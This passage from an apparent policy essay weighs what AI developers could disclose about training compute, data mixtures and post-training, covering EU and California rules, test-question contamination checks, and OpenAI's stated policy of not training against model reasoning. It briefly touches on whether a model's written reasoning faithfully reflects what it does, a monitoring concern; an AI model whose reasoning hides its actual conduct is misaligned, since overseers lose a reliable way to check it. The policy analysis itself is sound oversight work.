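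Toner's list is least convincing on the automation of research, because the evidence can also help competitors, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's assessment. Toner partly answers this by pointing out that companies can disclose information to the public, to the government, or to an auditor who works at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Evidence about automation could go to officials or auditors. The public would then have to trust their conclusions, so it is important that auditors can publish them freely.

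### Compute, data and post-training compared

How much a disclosure scheme should reveal depends on who needs each detail to check a safety claim and who could use it to build a model. These groups differ for training compute, data mixtures and post-training methods.

| Detail | A claim it could help check | Who needs it | Who could build with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | The model is below a legal threshold | A regulator | Hardly anyone, unless they also know the model's size or token count |
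| Data mixture | The developer kept test questions or hazardous text out of training | An evaluator who can search the data | Mainly developers with little compute |
| Post-training method | The model's written reasoning is good evidence of what it is doing | An evaluator who can inspect the training | Anyone with a capable base model |

A regulator needs one number for compute and an explanation of how the company measured it. The EU's AI Office can request both. California's threshold depends on compute, but the law doesn't require developers to publish the figure, so the public can't easily check whether a model is covered. Estimates based on a model's total size can be far off, as with DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, where the estimate would be 18 times too high. A developer could state publicly whether each model is above the threshold without giving rivals information that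 would help them build their own.

The proportions of books, code and web pages in a data mixture don't show whether test questions or instructions for making a weapon got into the data. The general description of the data in the EU form wouldn't show this either. To check, an evaluator has to search the text or a reliable index of it. The company could then publish the result, such as the share of test questions found in the training data, and keep the mixture secret. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason for all 13 companies in the index to leave out this figure.

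The fact about post-training that matters for safety may be only a small part of the method. METR took some reassurance from OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's reasoning. OpenAI can disclose this policy in a sentence without helping a rival with the algorithm, the tasks or the settings. Verifying it is harder, because a developer could sincerely describe such a policy and still be wrong, as Google's accidental penalty showed. The 400 words on training that EU officials can request might include the claim but couldn't prove it. An evaluator would have to inspect the code that calculates the rewards and check which parts of the model's output it uses.
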